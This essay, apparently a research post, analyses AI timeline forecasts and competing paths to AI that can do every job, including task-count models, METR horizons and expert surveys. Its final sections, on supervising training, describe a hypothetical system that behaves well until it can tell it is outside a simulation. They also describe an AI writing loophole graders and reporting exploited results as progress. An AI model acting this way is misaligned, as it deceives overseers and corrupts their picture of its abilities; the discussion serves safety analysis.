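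Yearly doubling is a demanding assumption, since after 4.8 years developers would have to train for tasks 29 times as fast as they did at the start. They probably couldn't do that by hiring alone. But *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI now helps generate and filter pretraining data and supplies the reward signal in some later training. By November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. Training capacity can therefore grow faster than the number of staff.

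If capacity keeps doubling, low coverage today is weak evidence that full coverage is far away. In the second row, developers have covered only 22% of the tasks two years before the end, and they finish more than half of the tasks in the final year.

The model's least realistic assumption is that all tasks are equally quick to train. Suppose 1% of tasks can be learned only from results that take ten years to arrive, as with some decisions in running a company. The full list would then take at least ten years to finish, regardless of growth. On the weak reading, a few such tasks could determine when the whole list is finished.

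### Forecasting one general model

On the general-training view, the date depends on when training becomes broad and large enough, rather than on how long it takes to train each skill. That can be just as hard to estimate. The best-known estimate is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on biological anchors, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She assumed that developers would train a single model capable of transforming the economy. She estimated how much computation this would take with 2020 methods, and then when someone could afford it.

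Cotra took her estimates from biology. At the low end, she put the computation that a human brain performs while growing up at roughly 10²⁴ operations. At the high end, she put the computation of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history at roughly 10⁴¹. Between these were estimates for a neural network with about the brain's capacity. In simplified form:

training computation ≈ (computation per second of experience) × (seconds of experience per useful signal) × (number of signals)

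The middle factor is 1 if the system learns something from every second of experience, and 86,400 if it has to work for a whole day before it finds out how well it did. In 2022, Cotra moved her median date from around 2050 to about 2040.

This calculation doesn't include the number of human skills, because it assumes that one model will learn them all. But its lowest and highest anchors for how much training is enough differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. If affordable computation doubled every year, developers would reach them about 56 years apart. Developers have since trained models with more than 10²⁴ operations without producing broad human-like AI, so the lowest estimate was too low for the methods they used. Someone who believes general training will work can therefore still expect it to take decades.

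### Extrapolating from software work

Many recent forecasts start from METR's time horizon instead, which avoids having to estimate the total amount of training. If a model's horizon is now h, the horizon it needs is H, and horizons double every d months, the wait is

t = d · log₂(H/h)

In May 2026, METR put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, meaning that the model completes tasks of that length 80% of the time. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, uses such figures to predict when an automated coder will arrive. It defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that an automated coder would require an 80% horizon of about one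 year of work.

A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon has to grow 645-fold, or 9.3 doublings. At Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling, this takes 37 months from May 2026, until mid-2029. At the group's earlier estimate of 5.5 months, it takes 51 months. Kokotajlo had previously set the requirement at three years of work, which would add only about six months at four months per doubling. His median forecast in April was mid-2028, earlier than this calculation gives, partly because the group's full model also includes AI speeding up research. His colleague Eli Lifland's median was mid-2030.

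By August the forecasters had become less happy with this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In their simple version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20, so uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028.

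Current uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of about 4 in April, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 delays the automated coder by about two years, to spring 2030. The further away the target is, the more the doubling time matters, and estimates of doubling time also depend partly on employees' opinions of their own speed.

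A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date. The AI Futures Project found this agreement somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the values for all three methods, and they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

Benchmarks also suggest that AI can complete much longer tasks than it does in actual use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data from inside two companies. At 80% success, models completed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the difference was expected, since METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer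 takes, and someone who knows the particular field may be up to ten times faster.

A constant 33-fold difference would delay an automated coder by only about 20 months, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. Four months is a short period, and people may give models messier tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. But if the slower growth continues, it could delay an automated coder by many years.

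### Whether the software trend applies to other work

Using METR's trend to forecast when AI could do most jobs also requires assuming that progress in software carries over to other work. METR measures horizons mostly on software tasks, and AI may improve more slowly in other areas. If horizons in an occupation doubled every 20 months, about the rate METR estimated for self-driving, the same 645-fold increase would take almost 16 years.

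On the strong reading, the software trend gives no information about bookkeeping, except perhaps how much developers are willing to spend. On the weak reading, other areas will follow when developers supply enough practice, so the delay depends on how easily they can build training environments and score the results. The general-training view best justifies using one trend for every area, because the gains would come from an ability that all these tasks share. The forecaster still has to measure how far behind each area starts.

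Some forecasters expect AI to automate AI research, which would then supply whatever skills AI still lacks. They don't assume that skill at coding turns into skill at law. In the task-count model, automating AI research amounts to a large increase in g. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects in mid-2028.

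In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier because of evidence about this route. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

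Less than three months earlier, the chance of so much acceleration from AI by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model. The model failed badly enough to need correction, but they could not reach firm conclusions about what had gone wrong. Several simpler extrapolations also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but most rely on the same recent acceleration. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of that acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. He also reports that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can't easily check how much AI contributed.

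Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn will solve efficient learning from experience, a problem people have worked on for the better part of a century. A reader of his essay replied that AI only has to speed up the usual research. If human-like continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the present pace, and AI takes over nearly all the coding within a few years, the remaining 5 to 15 years of work might take only 1 to 3. This reply is reasonable if coding and analysis limit the pace of research, but much less so if the field lacks an idea that more experiments won't supply.

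### Dates for human-level AI

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel he was 90% confident that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to events such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories, and the other half to doubts about unverifiable tasks. He expected AI to do all the work of writing software within one or two years.

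In December 2025, Patel forecast AGI "in the next decade or two", with human-level continual learning taking perhaps another 5 to 10 years. He expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work.

Demis Hassabis has quickly shortened his forecast for AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he expected it in five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and within two to three years in October. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that other outlets give different figures for his earlier forecasts. His colleague Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50%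 to 65% in November, according to Inc. Russia.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives much later dates. It reports an April and May survey of a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events. The institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a system would have to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour, and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

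The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. If we treat the experts' medians as one person's forecast, the chance is 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065, so an even chance comes somewhere between those dates. People often quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, which leaves out the 20% chance that it never happens.

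| Forecaster | Forecast made | What would exist | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | December 2025 | AI that can fully automate 95% of knowledge work | in the next decade or two |
| Amodei | February 2026 | a "country of geniuses in a data center" | 90% within ten years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2050, if before 2100 |
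| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| AI Futures Project's forecasters | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

These forecasts don't divide neatly by reading. Patel's criticism of current models is close to the weak reading, but the AGI he forecasts would learn on the job as people do, so his date is roughly when he expects the weak reading to stop being true. In an April interview, Hassabis also listed continual learning among the missing abilities, but he still expects AGI within three years. He and Patel partly agree about what AI lacks, but their estimates of how long it will take to add differ by years. Amodei and Patel disagree much more about learning, yet both their forecasts could come true if AGI arrives in 2035.

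The panel's experts may hold any of the three positions. An expert who expects general training to work could still give a late date because the definition covers every occupation or because the required computation is too expensive.

Recent AI progress has outpaced most forecasts, which is a reason to bring the later dates forward. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd also underestimated it. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. The institute's experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and Mythos had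 almost reached that before their survey closed.

Most of these misses concern benchmarks, where a computer can check the answers and developers can supply plenty of practice. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment so far. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than benchmark scores, and it also grew faster than expected. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, whereas superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. But someone who underestimated progress in mathematics and revenue hasn't necessarily misjudged how long it will take AI to master the last few occupations.

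### Every task and every occupation

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers about two milestones that ought to arrive at about the same time. High-level machine intelligence is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) calls them conceptually similar.

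These are the dates by which the combined forecasts gave each milestone a 50% chance:

| Answers collected | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

When AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, the answers were already more than 18 months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the response rate was about 10%, that 1,580 researchers remained in the analysis, and that people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. Other groups expect earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the previous year's forecasting survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, though that milestone leaves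 out physical work.

The two dates in each row are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. The surveys' authors say the reason for such a large difference is unclear, though the definitions and the form of the questions may contribute.

The wording may lead people to imagine different kinds of AI. "Every task" suggests a single system that is better than people at everything. "Any occupation", along with "could be built", suggests a separate machine for each job, which would mean estimating one date for surgeons, another for plumbers and another for judges. The last of these dates is likely to be very late.

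Suppose a researcher is 99.9% sure that machines will be able to do each of 1,000 occupations by a certain year. If success in each is independent of the others, the chance that machines will be able to do all 1,000 by then is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If a single general system will be able to do either all of them or none, the chance stays at 99.9%. Real occupations are somewhere in between, because they share some skills but each has its own difficulties.

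On this explanation, people who count one occupation at a time reason as if skills were separate, and they might give a much earlier date if asked about one general system. The 2023 results fit this fairly well. The dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart (2027 for every task and 2037 for every occupation), while the dates for a 50% chance were 69 years apart. In the fastest scenarios, a general system might reach both milestones at almost the same time, and counting separate occupations would matter mainly in the slower scenarios.

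Other explanations are possible. AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether machines could do the work and ignore whether employers would use them, but respondents asked about surgeons may still have thought of regulators and nervous patients. AI Impacts also put the question about every task to only some participants, so many probably never had to make the two dates agree. To test the explanation about counting, AI Impacts could ask the same people both questions in random order and have half of them list the hardest occupations first.

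We can't assume the later date is the more careful estimate. According to Todd, the median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each, in about 2054. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's model Claude published a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Inc. Russia reports that the proof passed its main independent technical checks within a week, although the institute that awards the prize has not yet recognised it. Researchers may be about as wrong about occupations, or they may be better at predicting when AI will do work that doesn't have a checkable answer.

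A more recent survey shows a similar contrast between one impressive achievement and a whole job. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, found that 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 5% of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. These answers are compatible, since a system could make one great discovery and still be unable to do most of what a nurse does in a week. But people also know the small tasks in their own job much better than those in a chemist's, and the more tasks they can list, the later they may expect AI to learn them all.

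## What path of development does each reading predict?

Two forecasters can agree on the year when AI will be able to do nearly all human work but expect very different paths to it. One might expect AI to take over a few occupations each year, while the other expects little change and then many occupations in quick succession. We will be able to see which pattern is emerging long before that year, so we can use it to test the readings.

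The strong reading leads most naturally to many specialised systems, and the general-training view to one system that can learn any job. The weak reading leads to one base model, with developers adding skills through targeted training. Under either the strong or the weak reading, AI systems might also build the training for each new skill themselves, which would remove most of the human work even if each skill still took a lot of practice.

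### Many specialised systems

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the best-known description of a world of specialised AI systems, a model he called Comprehensive AI Services. At the time, AI reached people mainly as services such as translation, speech recognition and internet search. Drexler expected the range of services to widen until it covered nearly every task. No single system would need to do everything, because some services would coordinate the others and combine their results.

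One of the services would be the development of new services. Drexler's argument for this has three steps:

1. Advances in AI will gradually make it possible to automate every human task.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will gradually make it possible to automate AI research.

Drexler presents the first step as a hypothesis, and his argument depends almost entirely on it. Someone who holds the strong reading could accept the whole argument and still expect automating research to take decades, since on that reading each of the many tasks in research would need separate training. Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

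Drexler's model doesn't require the strong reading, though. He wanted each system to have a narrow job, but he had no objection to broad knowledge. He thought a translation service could improve through transfer from learning psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, even if it only ever produced translations.

On this path, developers first automate work that many customers need in the same form and that comes with plenty of examples, such as translating documents or reading invoices. Automation spreads gradually, affecting parts of jobs before whole ones. A bookkeeper might hand over reading invoices one year and matching payments the next. Developers spend their money on a separate dataset and engineering team for each service, and on connecting the services.

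Some of what developers have built since 2019 fits this description. AlphaFold and the best weather models are specialists. Drexler also recommended separating development from use so that developers could test a stable product before release. Most current models keep the same weights after release. But he expected systems to be divided by task, and the main products aren't. The same language model translates, writes programs and reads invoices, and DeepSeek merged more than ten specialists into one model instead of selling them separately. Drexler titled a chapter "AGI agents offer no compelling value", but AI companies now compete over how long a general agent can work without help.

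Investors still fund specialised systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a start-up called Noeri that has raised $110 million to build many small systems, "each tuned to a place, a people or a problem". Noeri also wants its systems to keep learning after deployment. If that works, the systems could specialise the way people do, by starting with general abilities and then working in one place. A market full of specialised products would therefore not confirm the strong reading.

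A general model would be evidence against the separate-training path if it beat separately trained systems at most jobs, or if it learned a new job from much less practice than a new system needs. Pretraining already reduces the practice needed to learn many skills, so a world made up only of separately trained systems is unlikely.

### One system that can learn any job

If a system could learn new work about as easily as a person, firms could adopt it much as they hire new staff. Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, who argues that AGI will be able to do whatever skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants do to integrate into the economy immediately. Byrnes is replying to the common argument that AI will spread slowly because every new technology takes a long time to integrate.

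The comparison with immigrant workers answers one part of the argument well. A firm that hires an engineer from abroad doesn't reorganise itself around her, because she learns how the firm operates and adapts to it. The comparison is weaker on regulation and scale. An immigrant surgeon may wait years for a licence, and no country has taken in millions of identical surgeons in a month. Regulators and professional bodies could slow the adoption of even a system that needed no training.

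Patel thinks AI would otherwise be easier to hire than a person. It could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes and pick up what other copies had already learned there. Employers also find it hard to tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad choice is expensive. With AI, they could start another copy of a system that had worked well.

On this path, the order in which AI takes over jobs depends little on what developers trained it for. AI becomes able to do most computer-based jobs at about the same time, and employers start where mistakes do little harm and the law allows it. Manual work might follow soon after, since Patel thinks robots mainly lack a system that learns as people do. Current robotics practice suggests that no such system exists yet. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* describes men in virtual-reality headsets steering humanoid robots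 to open fridges and move pillows, and start-ups filming people at work to produce training data. A robot that learned chores the way a new cleaner does would need far fewer recordings.

Patel expects very large effects once such a learner exists. In an earlier essay, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he describes a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of a system work throughout the economy and combine what they learn. He thinks this could happen even if research on better algorithms had stopped.

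Patel doesn't expect continual learning itself to arrive suddenly. GPT-3 showed that in-context learning could be powerful but left a lot of room for improvement, and he thinks continual learning will develop the same way. He also expects other companies to work out how an early version operates and copy it, which would keep the first developer from dominating the market. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the change could be more abrupt. He suspects that models' inability to learn continually will last until someone discovers a trick, as happened when developers applied RL to models' written reasoning.

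Even gradual improvement could have sudden economic effects. Patel points out that the best people in a field produce a disproportionate share of its value, whereas copies of a model are all about equally capable. A model that matches the average researcher may therefore add less value than we would expect, but when it matches the best researcher, all its copies do so at once.

Most of the money on this path goes on computation, first to train one very capable model and then to run millions of copies. Patel notes that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he expects firms to spend trillions on AI that can do their work. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, at most about 1% of those wages. Revenue is an imperfect test of whether AI can do this work, because competition could push the price of AI labour far below the wage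 it replaces.

Slow adoption wouldn't refute the general-training view either, since it could come from regulation or caution. Stronger evidence against it would be a system that makes the same mistakes in its sixth month at a firm as in its first, despite having helpful colleagues and full access to the firm's files.

### One base model with many targeted skills

On the weak reading, developers keep improving a shared base model and give it extra practice in the skills that matter most to customers. AI first takes over work that many customers need and computers can check, such as programming and routine tasks in common office software. It later takes over work that depends on taste, on particular people or on results that take years.

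This is the closest match to development so far. *AI in 2025* (2025), an editorial accompanying a yearly review of safety research, describes that year's models as much more impressive than their predecessors but not proportionally more useful, with gains on some of the things developers had explicitly optimised. Patel likewise wrote that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but useful only as fast as the sceptics predicted. Both are personal impressions, and the revenue figures for 2026 suggest that usefulness has since risen quickly.

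It is unclear how far targeted training can extend into long jobs. Patel doubted that AI would soon do a small company's taxes, partly because a model might have to work for two hours before anyone could see whether it had succeeded. The reply in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* is that developers can divide the job into short pieces, such as finding a receipt or choosing the right menu item, and check each one. This makes training much easier, but the pieces have to be extremely reliable. Suppose a tax return takes 500 steps, mistakes are independent, and the model never corrects one. The chance of a perfect return is

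p⁵⁰⁰

where p is the chance of getting one step right. At p = 0.99 the model completes fewer than 1% of returns without a mistake, and at p = 0.9999 it completes about 95%. Real models can notice and correct some errors, so they need less reliability than this, but they also have to learn to notice.

By the same arithmetic, an occupation can change quite suddenly even if the underlying skills improve steadily. The change would look more gradual across the whole economy, because different jobs would change in different years. In his comments on Ngo's draft, Ben Garfinkel doubted that there would be a distinct "takeoff period" clearly more important than the years around it.

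Developers on this path spend heavily on environments and expert feedback. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of copied websites for about $20,000 each to train its ChatGPT Agent. At that price, 300 would cost $6 million. OpenAI can reuse these sites for later models, and records of earlier attempts go back into training. Barber and Denain also found that developers turn successful attempts into examples for supervised training. Because of this reuse, each new model costs less than the price of its environments suggests.

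Computation may be a tighter limit. Patel cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that RL compute would have to grow about a million-fold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. Ord pieced this together from a few published charts, so it is very uncertain. If it is roughly right, developers can't keep improving models by scaling up RL for long without more efficient methods.

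The world the weak reading predicts is less strange than it sounds, because people need expensive training too. As *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* points out, an American doctor goes through college, four years of medical school and four years of residency, and many employees cost more than they produce for years. Few firms have invested nearly as much in preparing an AI system for one role. As long as base models improve quickly, such an investment may be obsolete within months. If that improvement slowed, the investment would be worth more, and specialised training could spread.

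This path would look wrong if untargeted skills improved as fast as targeted ones, and if models came to need only about as much practice as a person to learn each new job. It would also look wrong if targeted training kept raising test scores but stopped making models better at the jobs the tests represent.

### AI that builds the training for each skill

Adam Gleave described another path in his exchange with Ngo. If several narrow AI systems were good at training other systems and at simulating valuable kinds of work, together they might quickly produce superhuman systems for most jobs. Employers would see AI master one occupation after another, although no individual system could generalise from one job to another.

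Ngo answered that this could happen in two ways. A new system might import knowledge from its parent, for example by starting with the parent's weights. He would count that as generalisation, because the new system would be using what the parent had learned elsewhere. Or the parent might only be good at building simulations and choosing training settings, and the new system would have to learn the job from its own practice. Ngo thought the second way was coherent but unlikely to replace chief executives, whose work offers too few trials to learn from.

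Gleave replied that such training would still take almost no human time, which is what matters most to an employer. If a bookkeeping system is ready in a week at a low price, the employer has little reason to care that it practised for the equivalent of a century. Ngo's measure, the time the system has to spend learning the task, matters when there are few opportunities to practise.

A reader of Patel's December 2025 essay made a more detailed case for this path. The reader suggests judging the whole collection of AI systems at a company instead of a single agent. Such a collection could learn from customers that it was bad at something, assign the equivalent of thousands of engineers to build environments for it, and update the model. Suppose a person needs E hours of experience to learn a skill, the AI needs k times as much, and n copies can practise at once and share everything they learn.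 The time required is then

t = kE / n

Patel imagines an AI that needs 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a skill but has tens of thousands of copies gathering it. If a person needs 200 hours to learn bookkeeping, 10,000 copies practising together would need 20 hours. Although the AI is a much less efficient learner, it learns faster than a person whenever the number of copies is greater than the multiple of data it needs. This is the best case, because it assumes that no two copies learn the same thing. Patel expects diminishing returns as the number of copies grows.

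Copies can sometimes replace waiting as well. A person might need to see three month-end closings before handling one alone, and the AI might need 3,000. Copies working at 3,000 firms would encounter that many in one month. This would take extra customers rather than extra chips, because each firm closes its books only once a month.

The reader makes an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies of an AI to fight 1,000 different wars. The same limit applies to ordinary work. An AI can learn how bookkeepers usually treat odd payments from ten thousand firms, but it can learn that a particular finance director approves them orally only from that director's firm. Copies working at other firms can't learn this, so they can't make up for the AI's inefficiency at learning.

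On this path, AI research and programming come first, since the AI needs them to build everything else. Jobs that give quick results and exist in similar form at thousands of workplaces come next. Jobs with slow results or only one possible place to practise come last. For common jobs, the change could be very fast because developers no longer have to wait for people to build each environment. Developers spend less on experts and more on computation, and have a strong reason to seek access to customers' work.

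*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a simple version might already work for the podcasting tasks on which Patel couldn't get models to improve. He thinks fine-tuning with a little RL would probably be enough, and that the AI could probably run the process itself. He also says that models learn less than people do from each update, and are worse at judging their own work in a way that stays reliable once training rewards a favourable judgement. The second weakness is particularly serious here because an AI that writes a grader with a loophole can train its successor to exploit the loophole and then record the result as progress.

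A reader of Redwood Research's blog proposed a milestone for this path, a model that writes most of the software another model needs to play *Pokémon*. Fable's six games for a tiny keyboard suggest that programming may no longer be the main obstacle. Building an environment whose scores carry over to real work is harder. This path would fail if people had to spend as many hours correcting each environment as they now spend building one, or if systems trained in AI-built environments kept failing at real firms.

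### Whether a poor learner can invent a better one

Many people who expect AI to arrive soon think automated researchers will figure out how to make AI learn as humans do. Patel doubts this because the automated researchers would lack that ability themselves. He compares the plan to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume.

He shows that copying alone may not help, but inventors don't need the ability they are trying to create. AlphaZero's developers couldn't play Go nearly as well as their program, and natural selection produced children's ability to learn without learning as they do. Learning efficiency is also fairly easy to measure. A researcher can train a small model by a new method and compare how many examples it needs with the number the old method needs. Automated researchers could test many ideas this way. They would do less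 well if methods that work in small models usually fail in large ones, or if success depends on an idea that can't be reached through a series of small improvements.

Patel also argues that developers' behaviour counts against the plan. A model doesn't need to make good PowerPoint slides to do AI research, so a company that expected automated researchers soon would have little reason to teach that skill. But companies need income before then, and customers want slides. Buying this training shows only that developers don't rely entirely on automated research, which is weaker evidence against the plan than Patel suggests.

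Daniel Kokotajlo treats this as his only serious disagreement with Patel about timing. In his reply to the earlier essay, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as well as people by the end of 2028, while Patel's date was 2032. They differed because Kokotajlo expected AI to speed up research first. *AI 2027* also includes a clumsy intermediate stage in which developers fine-tune a model on new workplace data every week, and later every day. This would need no breakthrough and would give firms some of the benefits of continual learning.

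Automated researchers could also run short of material to learn from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* calls one such problem a "paradigm tax". When AI first matches people at AI research, it will probably still generalise worse than they do and need more examples. It will partly compensate by drawing on the huge human literature about current models, but no such literature will exist for any new kind of system it discovers.

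Forethought nevertheless expects progress to accelerate, arguing that losing human data would slow each stage by roughly the same proportion. Suppose successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, and so on, for a total of 24 months. If each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and the total would be 36. But this conclusion depends on the proportional slowdown staying constant. If it started at a factor of 1.5 and doubled with each step, every improvement would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. That could plausibly happen if each new method were further than the last from anything people have written about.

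Evidence about how much AI already speeds up research is hard to interpret. Anthropic's employees reported a far larger speed-up than METR measured, and OpenAI's count of agent workdays measures effort, not results. These figures mainly concern work on models in general. To judge whether AI can produce skills by itself, we would need to know how many hours people spend on each new skill and whether that number is falling.

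### How much of a system's behaviour people can supervise

These paths also differ in how much of a system's behaviour people can check during training. Ngo discussed this with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had proposed iterated distillation and amplification. As Ngo understood it, this method aims to make AI safe by giving high scores to good behaviour on training tasks. Ngo objected that the more a system's behaviour depends on generalisation, the less of its training can be scored this way.

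In Ngo's extreme example, a system trains in a simulated world very unlike the real one until it can learn any real job with little or no further training. People could score its behaviour in the simulation, but if nothing there resembled medicine or bookkeeping, it would be unclear what counted as good behaviour. Developers might also be unable to simulate any important real task to see how the system would act.

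Christiano agreed that relying on generalisation with no fine-tuning would be "a pretty bad situation" and hard to reason about in advance. He hoped developers would also train the system on real situations in a way that discourages rare but catastrophic failures, perhaps by simulating what would look to the system like an opportunity to turn against its operators.

Matthew Graves thought developers could simulate most of the obvious opportunities, such as giving a robot the chance to steal the button that controls its reward. The difficult case is a system that behaves well until it has proof that it is outside the simulation. The proof could be the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody was known to have factored. Developers couldn't put the factors into a simulation because they wouldn't know them.

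With targeted training, the accountants who mark a bookkeeping system's entries can also see how it handles a payment that looks like fraud. A system that learns the job from colleagues may first encounter a suspicious payment at a real firm, with only a nearby colleague to supervise it. Its earlier training would still have some influence. In the emergent misalignment experiments, a habit learned from insecure code spread to unrelated conversations, and a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it. Supervising some tasks can therefore affect behaviour on many others, but the researchers discovered how far the habit had spread only by testing afterwards.

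If AI builds the training, every skill could have its own environment and grader. The graders would score almost all of the system's practice, but against standards written by another AI. People could inspect a sample of the graders, and would have to decide how many to check as the number of new skills grew faster than the number of people able to judge them.
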